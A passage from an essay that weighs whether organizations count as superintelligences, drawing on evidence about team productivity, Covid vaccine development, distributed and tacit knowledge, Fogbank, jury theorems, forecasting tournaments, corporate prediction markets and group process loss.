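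Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the 2015 study, provide the most careful evidence in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022). They sampled 201 GitHub projects across the whole range of team sizes, from 2 to 1,711 members, so that small projects would not dominate. They also excluded unusually large and small commits and matched up the different names one person might use. After adjusting for how many colleagues' code each programmer edited, and how much of it, they found that doubling the team went with 22 to 30 per cent less output per member. The decline appeared in all eight of their output measures, including commits and edited characters.

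A team that doubles in size and loses 22 to 30 per cent of its output per member still produces 40 to 56 per cent more in total, so the finding is compatible with a large advantage for big organizations. It comes from comparing existing teams, not from an experiment that assigned people to teams. Team size alone explained less than 15 per cent of the variation in output, so a well-run large team may easily outperform a badly run small one.

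### Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccine development in 2020 is strong evidence that money and people can hurry a project. New vaccines had typically taken about ten years, and the fastest, for mumps, had taken about four. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the American regulator authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine eleven months later.

Much of the time saved came from running stages at the same time. A company would normally wait for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and build its production lines only after trials had shown that the vaccine worked. In 2020 companies overlapped the trials and manufactured millions of doses before they knew whether anyone would use them. Regulators examined data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Governments also paid for several vaccines at once, so that if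 one failed, others would already be in development.

This speed was expensive. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $10 billion and supported six vaccines, of which only three had American authorization by the spring of 2021. Under the usual sequence, a disappointing early trial stops the spending. When the stages overlap, the factory has by then already made doses that the company or the government has to throw away.

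Some steps could not overlap, and the large final trials contained both kinds of work. To measure protection, researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease. If they needed 150 cases and one in 200 unvaccinated volunteers fell ill each month, they would wait 20 months with 1,500 unvaccinated volunteers but two months with 15,000. Moderna recruited about 30,000 people for its trial and Pfizer about 44,000, and roughly half the volunteers in each trial received a placebo.

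But extra volunteers could not shorten the three or four weeks between a person's two doses, or the time the immune system took to respond. They also could not speed up the safety checks, because the American regulator wanted at least half of the participants to have been observed for two months after their last dose.

These delays do not count against the organizations' intelligence, because a single mind of any speed would have had to wait too. The design work was already quick. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health drew on years of research on related viruses and settled on their vaccine's sequence within days of the virus's genome being published. The programme saved time mainly by removing the waits between stages, rather than by speeding up the thinking within them.

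### Throughput and latency

Organizations easily pass the test on throughput when the work can be divided. Gote and colleagues found that output per member falls as teams grow, but large teams still produce far more than individuals. If each doubling of team size raises total output by 40 to 56 per cent, a team about a thousand times as large, after ten doublings, would produce roughly 30 to 85 times as much. That is a small gain for a thousandfold increase in staff, but it is still more code than any one programmer could write by the same deadline. The extra code would not necessarily be better, though, and the advantage would be smaller for a job with fewer independent parts.

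Organizations do much less well on latency. They can speed up even a strictly serial task by giving each step to the person who does it fastest. They can also work in shifts, covering all 168 hours in a week instead of the 40 that an employee usually works. If handovers took no time, shifts alone would finish the task about four times sooner. But handovers take time because the next person has to understand what the last one was thinking, which is hardest when the task is a single difficult line of reasoning.

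These gains are small compared with the several orders of magnitude in Bostrom's definition. Taking eleven months instead of ten years is about an elevenfold speedup, in a programme that had exceptional funding and could do much of its work in parallel. A mind running ten thousand times as fast as a human brain would do ten years of thinking in about nine hours. No corporation or state comes close to that speed on a serial task, so none is a speed superintelligence.

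## Knowledge that no single member has

An organization that thinks no faster than its members can still draw on more knowledge than any one of them. Some of this knowledge is distributed, meaning many people each hold a part and nobody holds the whole. Some of it is tacit, meaning people use it but cannot fully put it into words.

Knowledge can be distributed without being tacit. If ten friends each memorize one digit of a phone number, they can write down the whole number in seconds. A cyclist's sense of balance is tacit but not distributed, since one person has all of it and still cannot explain it to a beginner. A factory that depends on hundreds of skilled workers has to bring their knowledge together and also find a way to teach what they cannot explain.

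### Hayek's market and Read's pencil

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind has all the facts an economy depends on. He was thinking mainly of temporary local facts, such as an idle machine or a cargo ship about to sail half empty, rather than scientific knowledge. Statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, so their totals leave out details that may matter to a decision. Hayek used this to argue against Soviet-style central planning and for leaving decisions to the people on the spot.

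Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. Either way, the price of tin rises. A canning company sees the higher price and uses less tin without knowing why it rose. Some buyers switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too, and other suppliers produce more. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek thought it "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all the information could have reached the same result.

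Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* applies a similar idea to manufacturing. Its narrator, a pencil, claims that nobody on earth knows how to make it. One person could learn how a factory puts graphite between two strips of wood, but could not also learn every other trade involved, from forestry and mining to making the steel for the saws.

Neither example describes an organization. A pencil company buys its graphite from people whose work its own staff need not understand, and Hayek noted that even a large factory relies on the market for roof tiles and stationery. Some of what looks like a corporation's knowledge therefore belongs to other firms. A commenter on the AI Impacts article observed that markets draw on many more minds than a corporation does.

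A market also has no goal of its own. Buyers and sellers have goals, and their dealings set prices, but nobody designed the price system to achieve anything. Hayek's argument shows that people can jointly solve a problem that none of them understands, but not that corporations or states can do so, since managers and officials mostly coordinate their staff with instructions instead of prices.

### Routines, colleagues and tools

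The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others but cannot say how they do it. A company cannot preserve this kind of knowledge just by asking employees to write a manual.

An organization can also preserve knowledge by keeping people practising it together. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that an organization's memory lies largely in its routines, the regular patterns of work that its members carry out. In a restaurant, a waiter brings an order to the kitchen, the grill cook starts the steak, and another cook begins the sauce when the steak is nearly ready. Each responds to a signal from someone else, and none of them needs a description of the whole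 sequence. If one cook leaves, the others can show a newcomer when to act. If everyone leaves at once, the owner may be unable to run the kitchen from the recipes alone.

Members also need to know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term "transactive memory" in the 1980s for a group's shared system of remembering who knows what. An engineer who knows little about corrosion can still solve a corrosion problem quickly if she knows which colleague to call.

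In a 1991 experiment, Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond asked dating couples and pairs of strangers to memorize facts on various subjects. The couples remembered more between them than the strangers did. But when the experimenters told each person which subjects to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, probably because the instructions disrupted the couples' existing division of labour. Managers who reorganize a department may do similar damage even if every employee stays. Knowing who knows what also doesn't ensure that people use that expertise, and groups often fail to pool what their members know.

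Tools and the layout of a workplace can store knowledge too. If the designer of a surgical tray gives every instrument a shaped slot, a nurse can see at once that a clamp is missing without remembering the full list.

### Fixing a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation aboard a US Navy ship, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins showed how people and tools work together. Near land, the crew must determine the ship's position often, sometimes every three minutes.

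Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, measure the compass directions of landmarks through a sight. A recorder tells them when to measure, listens to their readings over a telephone and writes them in a log. A plotter then draws the readings on a chart. If a lighthouse lies at 040 degrees from the ship, the ship is somewhere on a line running from the lighthouse in the opposite direction, 220 degrees. A second landmark gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. A third line provides a check. The three rarely meet at one point, but if they form a large triangle, somebody has probably made a mistake. The plotter then estimates where the ship will be for the next set of readings and chooses landmarks for it.

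The sailors at the sights can see the lighthouse but do not work out the position. The plotter does that from numbers that others have measured, so during the procedure the team computes something that no member computes alone.

The tools also spare the crew much of the thinking. The chart contains the work of surveyors whom the crew will never meet. Navigators also use the three-minute rule: to find how many yards a ship travels in three minutes, the plotter adds two zeros to its speed in knots (nautical miles per hour). A ship moving at 10 knots, for example, travels about 1,000 yards. The rule works because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, but the plotter need not know this.

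However, Hutchins also described how one sailor can do the whole job alone in open water, where fixes are less frequent. So the team does something that no single member is doing, though one of them could. Its main advantage over its best member is that it can produce fixes quickly enough to navigate near land.

A breakdown on the same ship is better evidence of group-level thinking. The main compass failed as the ship entered harbour, so the sailors could measure directions only relative to the bow. The recorder and plotter had to convert each reading by adding the ship's magnetic heading and two corrections. For three landmarks, this takes nine additions if they convert each reading separately, but five if they add the heading and corrections together once and reuse the total. The two men started haphazardly and, after a few dozen readings, settled into an efficient way of sharing the sums.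 Hutchins concluded that the team had found this method before either man understood it.

If he was right, a group can improve its reasoning without any member planning the improvement. But one person with a pencil could have made this modest discovery in a few minutes.

### Fogbank

Knowledge that depends on people working together can disappear when they stop. One example is Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in the W76 nuclear warhead, which is carried on US Navy submarines. Workers at a plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. The plant closed in the 1990s, and the government dismantled everything except a small pilot plant.

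In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the NNSA no longer knew how to make it. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. The NNSA considered a substitute that was easier to make but abandoned the idea, partly because it was confident that it could repeat what it had done before. A review of its work on an earlier warhead had warned that this assumption is often wrong.

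In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches of new Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due that September, was a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains the cause, summarizing a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Engineers had reconstructed the process from old records, and their version produced a purer material than the original. But the warhead needed one of the old impurities, so they had to change the process to put it back. The original makers had never documented or controlled this impurity, apparently because they did not know that it mattered. This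 goes beyond tacit knowledge, which can be learned by watching a skilled worker, because none of the old factory's staff understood why their process produced the right material.

The NNSA disputed that it had forgotten anything. It attributed the trouble to building a complex production line from scratch, but admitted that retirements had made this harder (statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009).

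Poor management contributed, so the $69 million cannot be attributed to lost knowledge alone. The new factory opened about a year late, and GAO noted that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. The NNSA had also cut back experiments at the pilot plant to pay for other work.

### Lockheed's forgotten experience

One way to measure how quickly such knowledge fades is to study aircraft production. In *Learning and Forgetting*, the economist Lanier Benkard (2000) analysed the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984.

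At first the workers improved rapidly. The 112th aircraft, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours of labour, about one-sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a peak at the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed completed in March 1980, although under the usual theory of learning by doing they should have kept falling.

Demand for the L-1011 was erratic, and yearly output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft. When production falls, a manufacturer lays off workers and often cannot rehire them when orders recover. Lockheed's union contract also gave senior employees a claim to better jobs, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Benkard pointed out that a company can therefore lose its experience even if no individual forgets anything.

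He represented the company's experience as a stock that grows with each aircraft and shrinks every month. If *E* is the stock and *q* is the number of aircraft built in a month, then on his estimate

*E* next month = 0.96 × *E* this month + *q*

With 4 per cent lost each month, about 61 per cent (0.96¹²) of the experience a factory has at the start of a year survives to the end of it. At a constant rate of production, the stock of experience levels off when monthly losses equal monthly output, at 25 times that output. A factory building 42 aircraft a year would level off with about 88 aircraft's worth of experience. At 4 a year, it would eventually have about 8, however many it had built in the past. Benkard estimated that each halving of the stock raises the labour needed per aircraft by more than half.

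The equation leaves out a second problem, the introduction of a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage. Only about 70 per cent of the experience from one version carried over to the other. Benkard also considered a 1977 strike and the strain of building several versions at once, but neither explained the rise in labour as well as forgetting did. He had no records of individual employees, so he could not determine how much experience Lockheed lost through staff changes and how much through people getting out of practice. A company might one day be able to copy a trained AI system, but it cannot copy an experienced machinist, so it has to keep training people to stay as capable as it was.

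### Whether a group can think

Knowledge counts towards collective intelligence only when the members can use it to do something. A national library contains far more knowledge than any reader has, but it solves no problems. Lockheed's workforce used its knowledge to build airliners, which no employee could have done alone by the same deadline.

It is harder to decide whether the organization itself was thinking. Hutchins argued that a navigation team has cognitive properties different from those of its members. The philosopher Robert Rupert, among others, doubts that groups have minds. On this view, once someone has explained what each sailor saw, said and wrote, there is no additional thinking to attribute to the team.

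In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups are agents in their own right. They say an agent must have a picture of the world, goals, and the ability to act on both. A company can meet these conditions, but Hayek's market does not, because it has no goals.

They mainly argue that a group's views may differ from those of its members. In an example adapted from theirs, three colleagues consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the group should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the cost is bearable.

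| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable cost? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the three reasons and follow the results, they will buy the device, although every one of them thinks they should not. If they vote only on the purchase, they will reject it, although a majority accepts each reason for buying it. To be consistent, the group has to adopt at least one view that most of its members reject.

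This is a good reply to the view that a group's opinion is simply what most of its members believe. It requires no mysterious group mind, and List and Pettit don't propose one, since people cast all the votes and chose the voting rule. But it does little to support Hillis, because a view that no member holds may be worse than any member's own view. If Ann is right about the cost, the group would have done better to listen to her.

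## Combining many judgments by votes, averages and markets

A vote can leave a group with a worse answer than its best-informed member would have given, as in Ann's case. A vote or an average can also, without improving anyone's thinking, make a group more accurate than any of its members, because people's mistakes partly cancel out if they do not all make the same ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

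In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet set out his jury theorem, which applies to majority votes on yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty.

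If three voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, because on average about 61 vote correctly and the number rarely falls below 51.

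If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the result reverses, and a majority vote among 101 people is right only about 2 per cent of the time. A large electorate is therefore almost certain to get the wrong answer on a question that misleads most people.

The theorem assumes that all voters are equally good, but organizations employ people of very different ability. If one of three voters is right 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, so the group would do better to let the expert decide. If the same expert votes with a hundred 60 per cent voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Majority voting can therefore beat a group's best member, but it may need many voters.

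### Galton's ox

Averaging combines numerical estimates, as voting combines answers to yes-or-no questions. If one person guesses that a jar holds 900 sweets and another guesses 1,100, and the true number is 1,010, their average is off by only 10. If both had guessed too high, the average would have been less accurate than the better guess.

The most famous example is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton described in *Vox Populi* (1907). Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Some were butchers and farmers, while others probably relied on hearsay or fancy. Galton found 787 usable guesses. He reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

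Both numbers were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the middle guess was 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton published only after a reader asked for it, matched the true weight.

Luck played only a small part in this. The guesses had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 62 pounds. If the errors were independent and centred on the truth, the average of 787 guesses would typically miss by 62/√787, or about 2 pounds.

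One visitor also guessed exactly 1,197 pounds, so the crowd only tied with its most accurate member. But nobody could have identified that person beforehand, and among 787 people someone is likely to come very close by chance. It would be fairer to compare the crowd with the butcher who had the best record over many oxen. Galton's cards don't allow that comparison because they came from a single competition.

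### How shared errors limit a crowd

People in the same organization rarely make independent mistakes, because they read the same reports, learned the same methods and listen to the same managers. Each person's error can be divided into an individual part and a part shared with colleagues. Averaging their judgments removes only the individual part.

The size of the effect depends on *r*, the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If *s*² is the variance of one judge's error (its average squared size, when errors centre on zero), then for *n* equally good judges

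variance of the average = *s*² (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first does not. This table gives the variance of the average as a percentage of one judge's.

| Number of judges | Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | Partly shared errors (*r* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 36 |
| 25 | 4 | 23.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 20.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the average of an unlimited crowd is no more accurate than the average of five independent judges. The crowd's typical error is about 45 per cent (√0.2) of one judge's. An expert whose typical error is smaller than that will beat the crowd however many people join it. The same limit applies to a crowd of AI systems if they tend to make the same mistakes.

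A company often gets better estimates by consulting a few people with different training than by consulting hundreds from one department.

### The Good Judgment Project

The most thorough test of these ideas on real events was a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. IARPA, an agency that funds research for the American intelligence services, sponsored it. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, won in each of the first two years.

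*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments the project ran inside the tournament. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams, and gave some of them 45 minutes of training in probability. In the second year, they put 60 of the best forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of twelve.

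They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. The second-year averages for questions open at least a month were as follows.

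| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Working in a team reduced the scores of untrained forecasters by 17 to 38 per cent (lower scores are better). Team members shared news articles and criticized one another's reasoning, then made their own forecasts. The scores are for these individual forecasts, so the improvement did not come from averaging.

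Discussion could still make a large crowd's average less accurate, even if it made each person more accurate. Suppose it cuts each person's error variance from 100 to 70 but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.4. By the formula above, the variance of the average falls from about 47 to 42 for three people but rises from 20 to 28 for an unlimited crowd.

The project also combined the forecasts statistically. According to Mellers and colleagues, its best method gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts and pushed the combined probability away from 50 per cent. The last step makes sense when people hold different evidence. If two forecasters start at 50 per cent and each finds an independent clue that justifies 70 per cent, their average is 70. But someone who had both clues should say about 84 per cent, because multiplying the two odds of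 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9. The combined probability can therefore rightly be further from 50 per cent than any of the individual forecasts.

Mellers and colleagues credit these methods with a further reduction in error, but do not give its size in their article. They also do not compare the combined forecast with the best individual's, which would be the most direct test of Hillis's claim. The table suggests that choosing good forecasters matters at least as much as combining the judgments of ordinary ones, since the superforecasters did far better than the regular teams. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by Mellers and several of the same colleagues, reported that differences in skill between forecasters were fairly stable over the two years, so an organization can find its best forecasters in advance. But the superforecasters also had each other's help and worked much harder,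 making nearly eight forecasts per question on average, compared with fewer than two in regular teams. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of talent from the effects of teamwork and effort.

Almost all the forecasters did badly on one question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, slightly worse than untrained people working alone. A low probability may have been perfectly reasonable, but averaging cannot correct the error when everyone errs in the same direction.

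### Prediction markets inside companies

A prediction market combines judgments through betting. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a product launches on time and nothing otherwise. A price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70 per cent. Anyone who thinks the probability is higher has a reason to buy, which raises the price. People who are confident can bet more, and those who keep losing tend to leave, so the market gives more weight to better forecasters without a manager having to identify them.

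Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. At Ford, employees bet on weekly sales of six kinds of vehicle, which the company already employed an expert to forecast. The market's mean squared error was about 25 per cent lower than the expert's, which corresponds to a typical error about 14 per cent smaller. With only 78 forecasts to compare, a difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally good.

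The evidence from the other firms, Google and Koch, is statistically stronger, but the markets there were compared with weaker forecasts. Neither firm had official forecasts, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred them from the ranges and thresholds that knowledgeable employees had chosen when they set up the contracts. The markets' mean squared error was 27 per cent lower than that of the inferred forecasts at Google and 8 to 9 per cent lower at Koch. Those employees may have taken less care than Ford's expert did. Cowgill had also helped to create Google's markets, although he and Zitzewitz reported the markets' faults in detail.

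The main fault was optimism. In Google's markets on project deadlines, contracts on the good outcome were overpriced by an estimated 24 percentage points. Staff working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success. Contracts on good outcomes also became 3 to 4 points more expensive after Google's share price rose by 2 per cent, which suggests that a shared mood was affecting traders across the company. An earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. More experienced traders bet against the optimism, and it had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data.

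Companies do not always welcome an accurate forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after its prices pointed to trouble with a project. At Google, by contrast, low prices led a senior executive to rethink a search for a new manager that had failed for six quarters in a row, and the company filled the post that quarter.

Schwarz built a second prediction market at Google in 2020 and tried to use it to forecast how much computing equipment the company would need. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), he wrote that most of the managers responsible agreed the market would make their forecasts more accurate, but they cared more about having a process that many teams could inspect and adjust. The market's questions about AI were also the wrong ones. Employees bet on when Google would put language models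 into its own products, but executives, who were surprised by ChatGPT's success, would have wanted to know what Microsoft and OpenAI were about to do.

Schwarz also mentioned a 2024 comparison between this market's traders and PaLM 2, a Google language model. The model did much better than chance but worse than the traders. Later models are far more capable, so the result doesn't show how AI forecasters compare with human crowds today.

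### Whether outsiders can beat a company

Arbital uses a demanding standard to argue that corporations are not superintelligences. Its *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient, relative to an observer, if it never makes a mistake the observer could have predicted.

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot tell in advance whether its estimates will be too high or too low. The usual example is the price of a heavily traded share. The price may turn out to be badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict the direction of the error. Google's early markets failed this test, because anyone who knew about their optimism could have improved the forecasts by subtracting a few points. Arbital allows that a few companies with large, well-funded internal markets may pass it on some questions, but most companies have no such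 markets.

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can never think of a better way to achieve the agent's own goals. Companies fall short, since employees and investors often notice a better strategy than the one the company is following. An efficient share price does not prevent bad strategy, because it can accurately value a badly run company. If investors know that a chief executive is wasting money, the price will already be lower, so they cannot profit simply by being right about the waste.

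In a reply below the AI Impacts article, its author objected that efficiency is relative. A company may be inefficient compared with a whole market but efficient compared with an individual or small group. Arbital's own chess example supports this. In it, an ordinary player should assume that a strong chess program's strange moves are good, but a grandmaster with hours to think might occasionally find a better move.

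The reply is correct, but it does not rescue the corporation on Hillis's terms, because the relevant observers include the company's own best employees, who often see its mistakes. But Arbital's standard is too strict for judging his claim. A forecaster who beats everyone in the world on average but always overestimates rainfall by 5 per cent would be superhuman and still inefficient. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly noted that a system can be smarter than people in many important ways without being smarter in every way. A large company also has thousands of critics, and a few will have recommended the better plan by luck, like the visitor who guessed the ox's exact weight, so an employee counts against Hillis's claim only if they could have improved on the company's decisions repeatedly and in advance.

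### Why averaging does not work for plans

Prediction markets can make a company's beliefs more accurate, but no comparable method exists for its plans. The average of two numerical guesses may be closer to the truth than either guess, but there is often no useful compromise between two plans. For example, if half of a group of hikers wants to pass a lake on the left and half on the right, the average route crosses the lake.

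Voting avoids this when people choose between whole plans. Voting on each part separately can go wrong because the parts depend on one another. A majority might choose a cheap factory in one vote and a product that only an expensive factory can make in the next. Ann and her colleagues similarly accepted every reason for a purchase that none of them wanted.

Markets can also help choose between plans that already exist. Traders can bet on what sales would be if a company launched one product, and separately on what they would be if it launched another. Ford tried something similar by having employees bet on which features would appeal to focus groups, and it said the trading helped it decide against an in-car vacuum cleaner. Even in this simple version, prices were at first much too high for features with only lukewarm support among employees, as Cowgill and Zitzewitz found in the two weeks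 they examined.

Designing a plan is much harder than choosing between two finished ones. A plan with only 20 yes-or-no decisions has more than a million possible versions, and traders could seriously consider only a handful. Arbital argues that nobody knows how to get a good nuclear reactor design by spending a hundred million dollars on a prediction market. Engineers would still have to draw up the designs before anyone could bet on them.

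## Why groups often do worse than their best member

Organizations mostly leave planning to small groups of people who talk to one another, because nobody knows how to get a plan out of an average or a market. In conversation, people can correct each other's mistakes and build on each other's ideas. They can also fail to use what they know, and psychologists have studied several ways a group can achieve less than its members' abilities would allow.

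### Steiner's account of process loss

The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the standard account of these failures in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), which he reduced to a formula:

actual performance = potential performance − process loss

A group's potential is what its members could achieve if they combined their abilities perfectly. Process loss is how far they fall short of it, for example because they pull on a rope at different moments or ignore the person who has the right answer.

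A group's potential depends on the kind of task. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, explain the three kinds that researchers have studied most. In an additive task, such as pulling a rope, the potential is the sum of what the members could do alone. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a riddle, only one person needs to succeed, so the group's potential is that of its best member. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, everyone has to succeed, so the weakest member sets the limit. If each of five climbers has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting past an overhang, the party has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵), and every extra climber lowers it.

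Disjunctive tasks matter most for Hillis's claim, because much intellectual work depends on somebody finding the answer. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five people with a 30 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The group could therefore solve nearly three times as many problems as any one member.

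Suppose five people each solve 30 per cent of a set of problems, independently of one another. At least one of them will find the answer to 83 per cent of the problems, but the group will solve that many only if it adopts the right answer whenever anyone has it. That is easy when an answer is obviously right once someone has said it, but otherwise the other members may reject it. If the group accepts a correct answer only when at least two members have found it, it solves 47 per cent of the problems. If at least three must have found it, the group solves only 16 per cent, about half as many as one person working alone.

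Rank can also determine whose answer a group chooses. In an experiment that Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe, Torrance (1954) gave a problem to three-person US Air Force crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. One crew in ten failed to choose the correct solution when the pilot had found it before the discussion, compared with one in three when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it.

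Unequal ability can make a group do worse than its best member even when no one outranks anyone else. According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, pairs of people with similar skill at a visual task gained from deciding together, while pairs with very different skill did worse than their better member, perhaps because people give a weaker partner's opinion too much weight. If two people with independent errors average their estimates, and their typical errors are 10 and 15, the average has a typical error of about 9, which is smaller than either person's. If the weaker partner's typical error is 20, the average has a typical error of about 11, which is larger than the better partner's 10.

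### Lost effort and poor timing

Process loss appears even when nobody has to choose between answers. The engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope, alone and in groups. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that individuals averaged 63 kilograms, groups of three 160 and groups of eight 248. A group of eight therefore pulled only 49 per cent as hard as eight people pulling separately.

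The rope pullers may have been trying less hard or pulling at slightly different times. To separate these causes, Latané and colleagues tested shouting. They put male students in groups of six, blindfolded them and gave them headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so that nobody could hear himself or anyone else. Before each trial, the experimenters told the students who would shout. Sometimes they told one student that others would shout with him when he was shouting alone.

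In an experiment by Latané and colleagues, students who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them produced 74 per cent as much sound as when they knew they were alone. Poor coordination could not explain this drop, because nobody else was shouting. The researchers called the reduced effort "social loafing". In real groups of six, output per person fell to 36 per cent. The further drop came from poor coordination, since people shouted in different directions and at slightly different moments, and their sound waves partly cancelled out. Across pairs and groups of six combined, the researchers attributed about half the loss to reduced effort and half to poor coordination.

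People do not always loaf in groups. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe experiments by Williams and Karau (1991) in which people asked to think of ideas worked harder than usual if they expected a weak partner and cared about the result.

On additive tasks, loafing and poor coordination do not usually make a group do worse than its best member. Six people working at 36 per cent of capacity still produce about twice as much as one person working alone, so the best member would have to be more than twice as good as the average member to beat the group. The experiments show that groups waste effort, but not that they do worse than individuals.

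### Waiting to speak

Generating ideas might seem to suit groups better, because one person's idea can prompt another's. Alex Osborn, who popularized brainstorming, claimed that people would produce far more and better ideas together than separately. To test this, researchers compare a real group with a "nominal group", the same number of people working alone. They combine the individual lists and count repeated ideas once.

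Real groups nearly always produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) tried to find out why. In one experiment, 60 psychology students in groups of four spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some groups talked in one room, while the members of other groups sat in separate rooms with microphones. In two conditions, a light came on whenever someone spoke, and the others had to wait until it went out. In a third, the lights still worked but the students could ignore them.

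| How the four students worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Talking in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing nobody | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone, with no lights | 106 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by more than half, whether or not the students could hear each other. Each condition had only three groups, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance, but the gap between waiting and not waiting was far too large to be chance.

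Talk filled only 73 per cent of the session in the groups that shared a room, so the groups had not simply run out of time. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed instead that waiting to speak interferes with the thinking that produces ideas. A person holding on to one idea until the others finish may be unable to develop the next.

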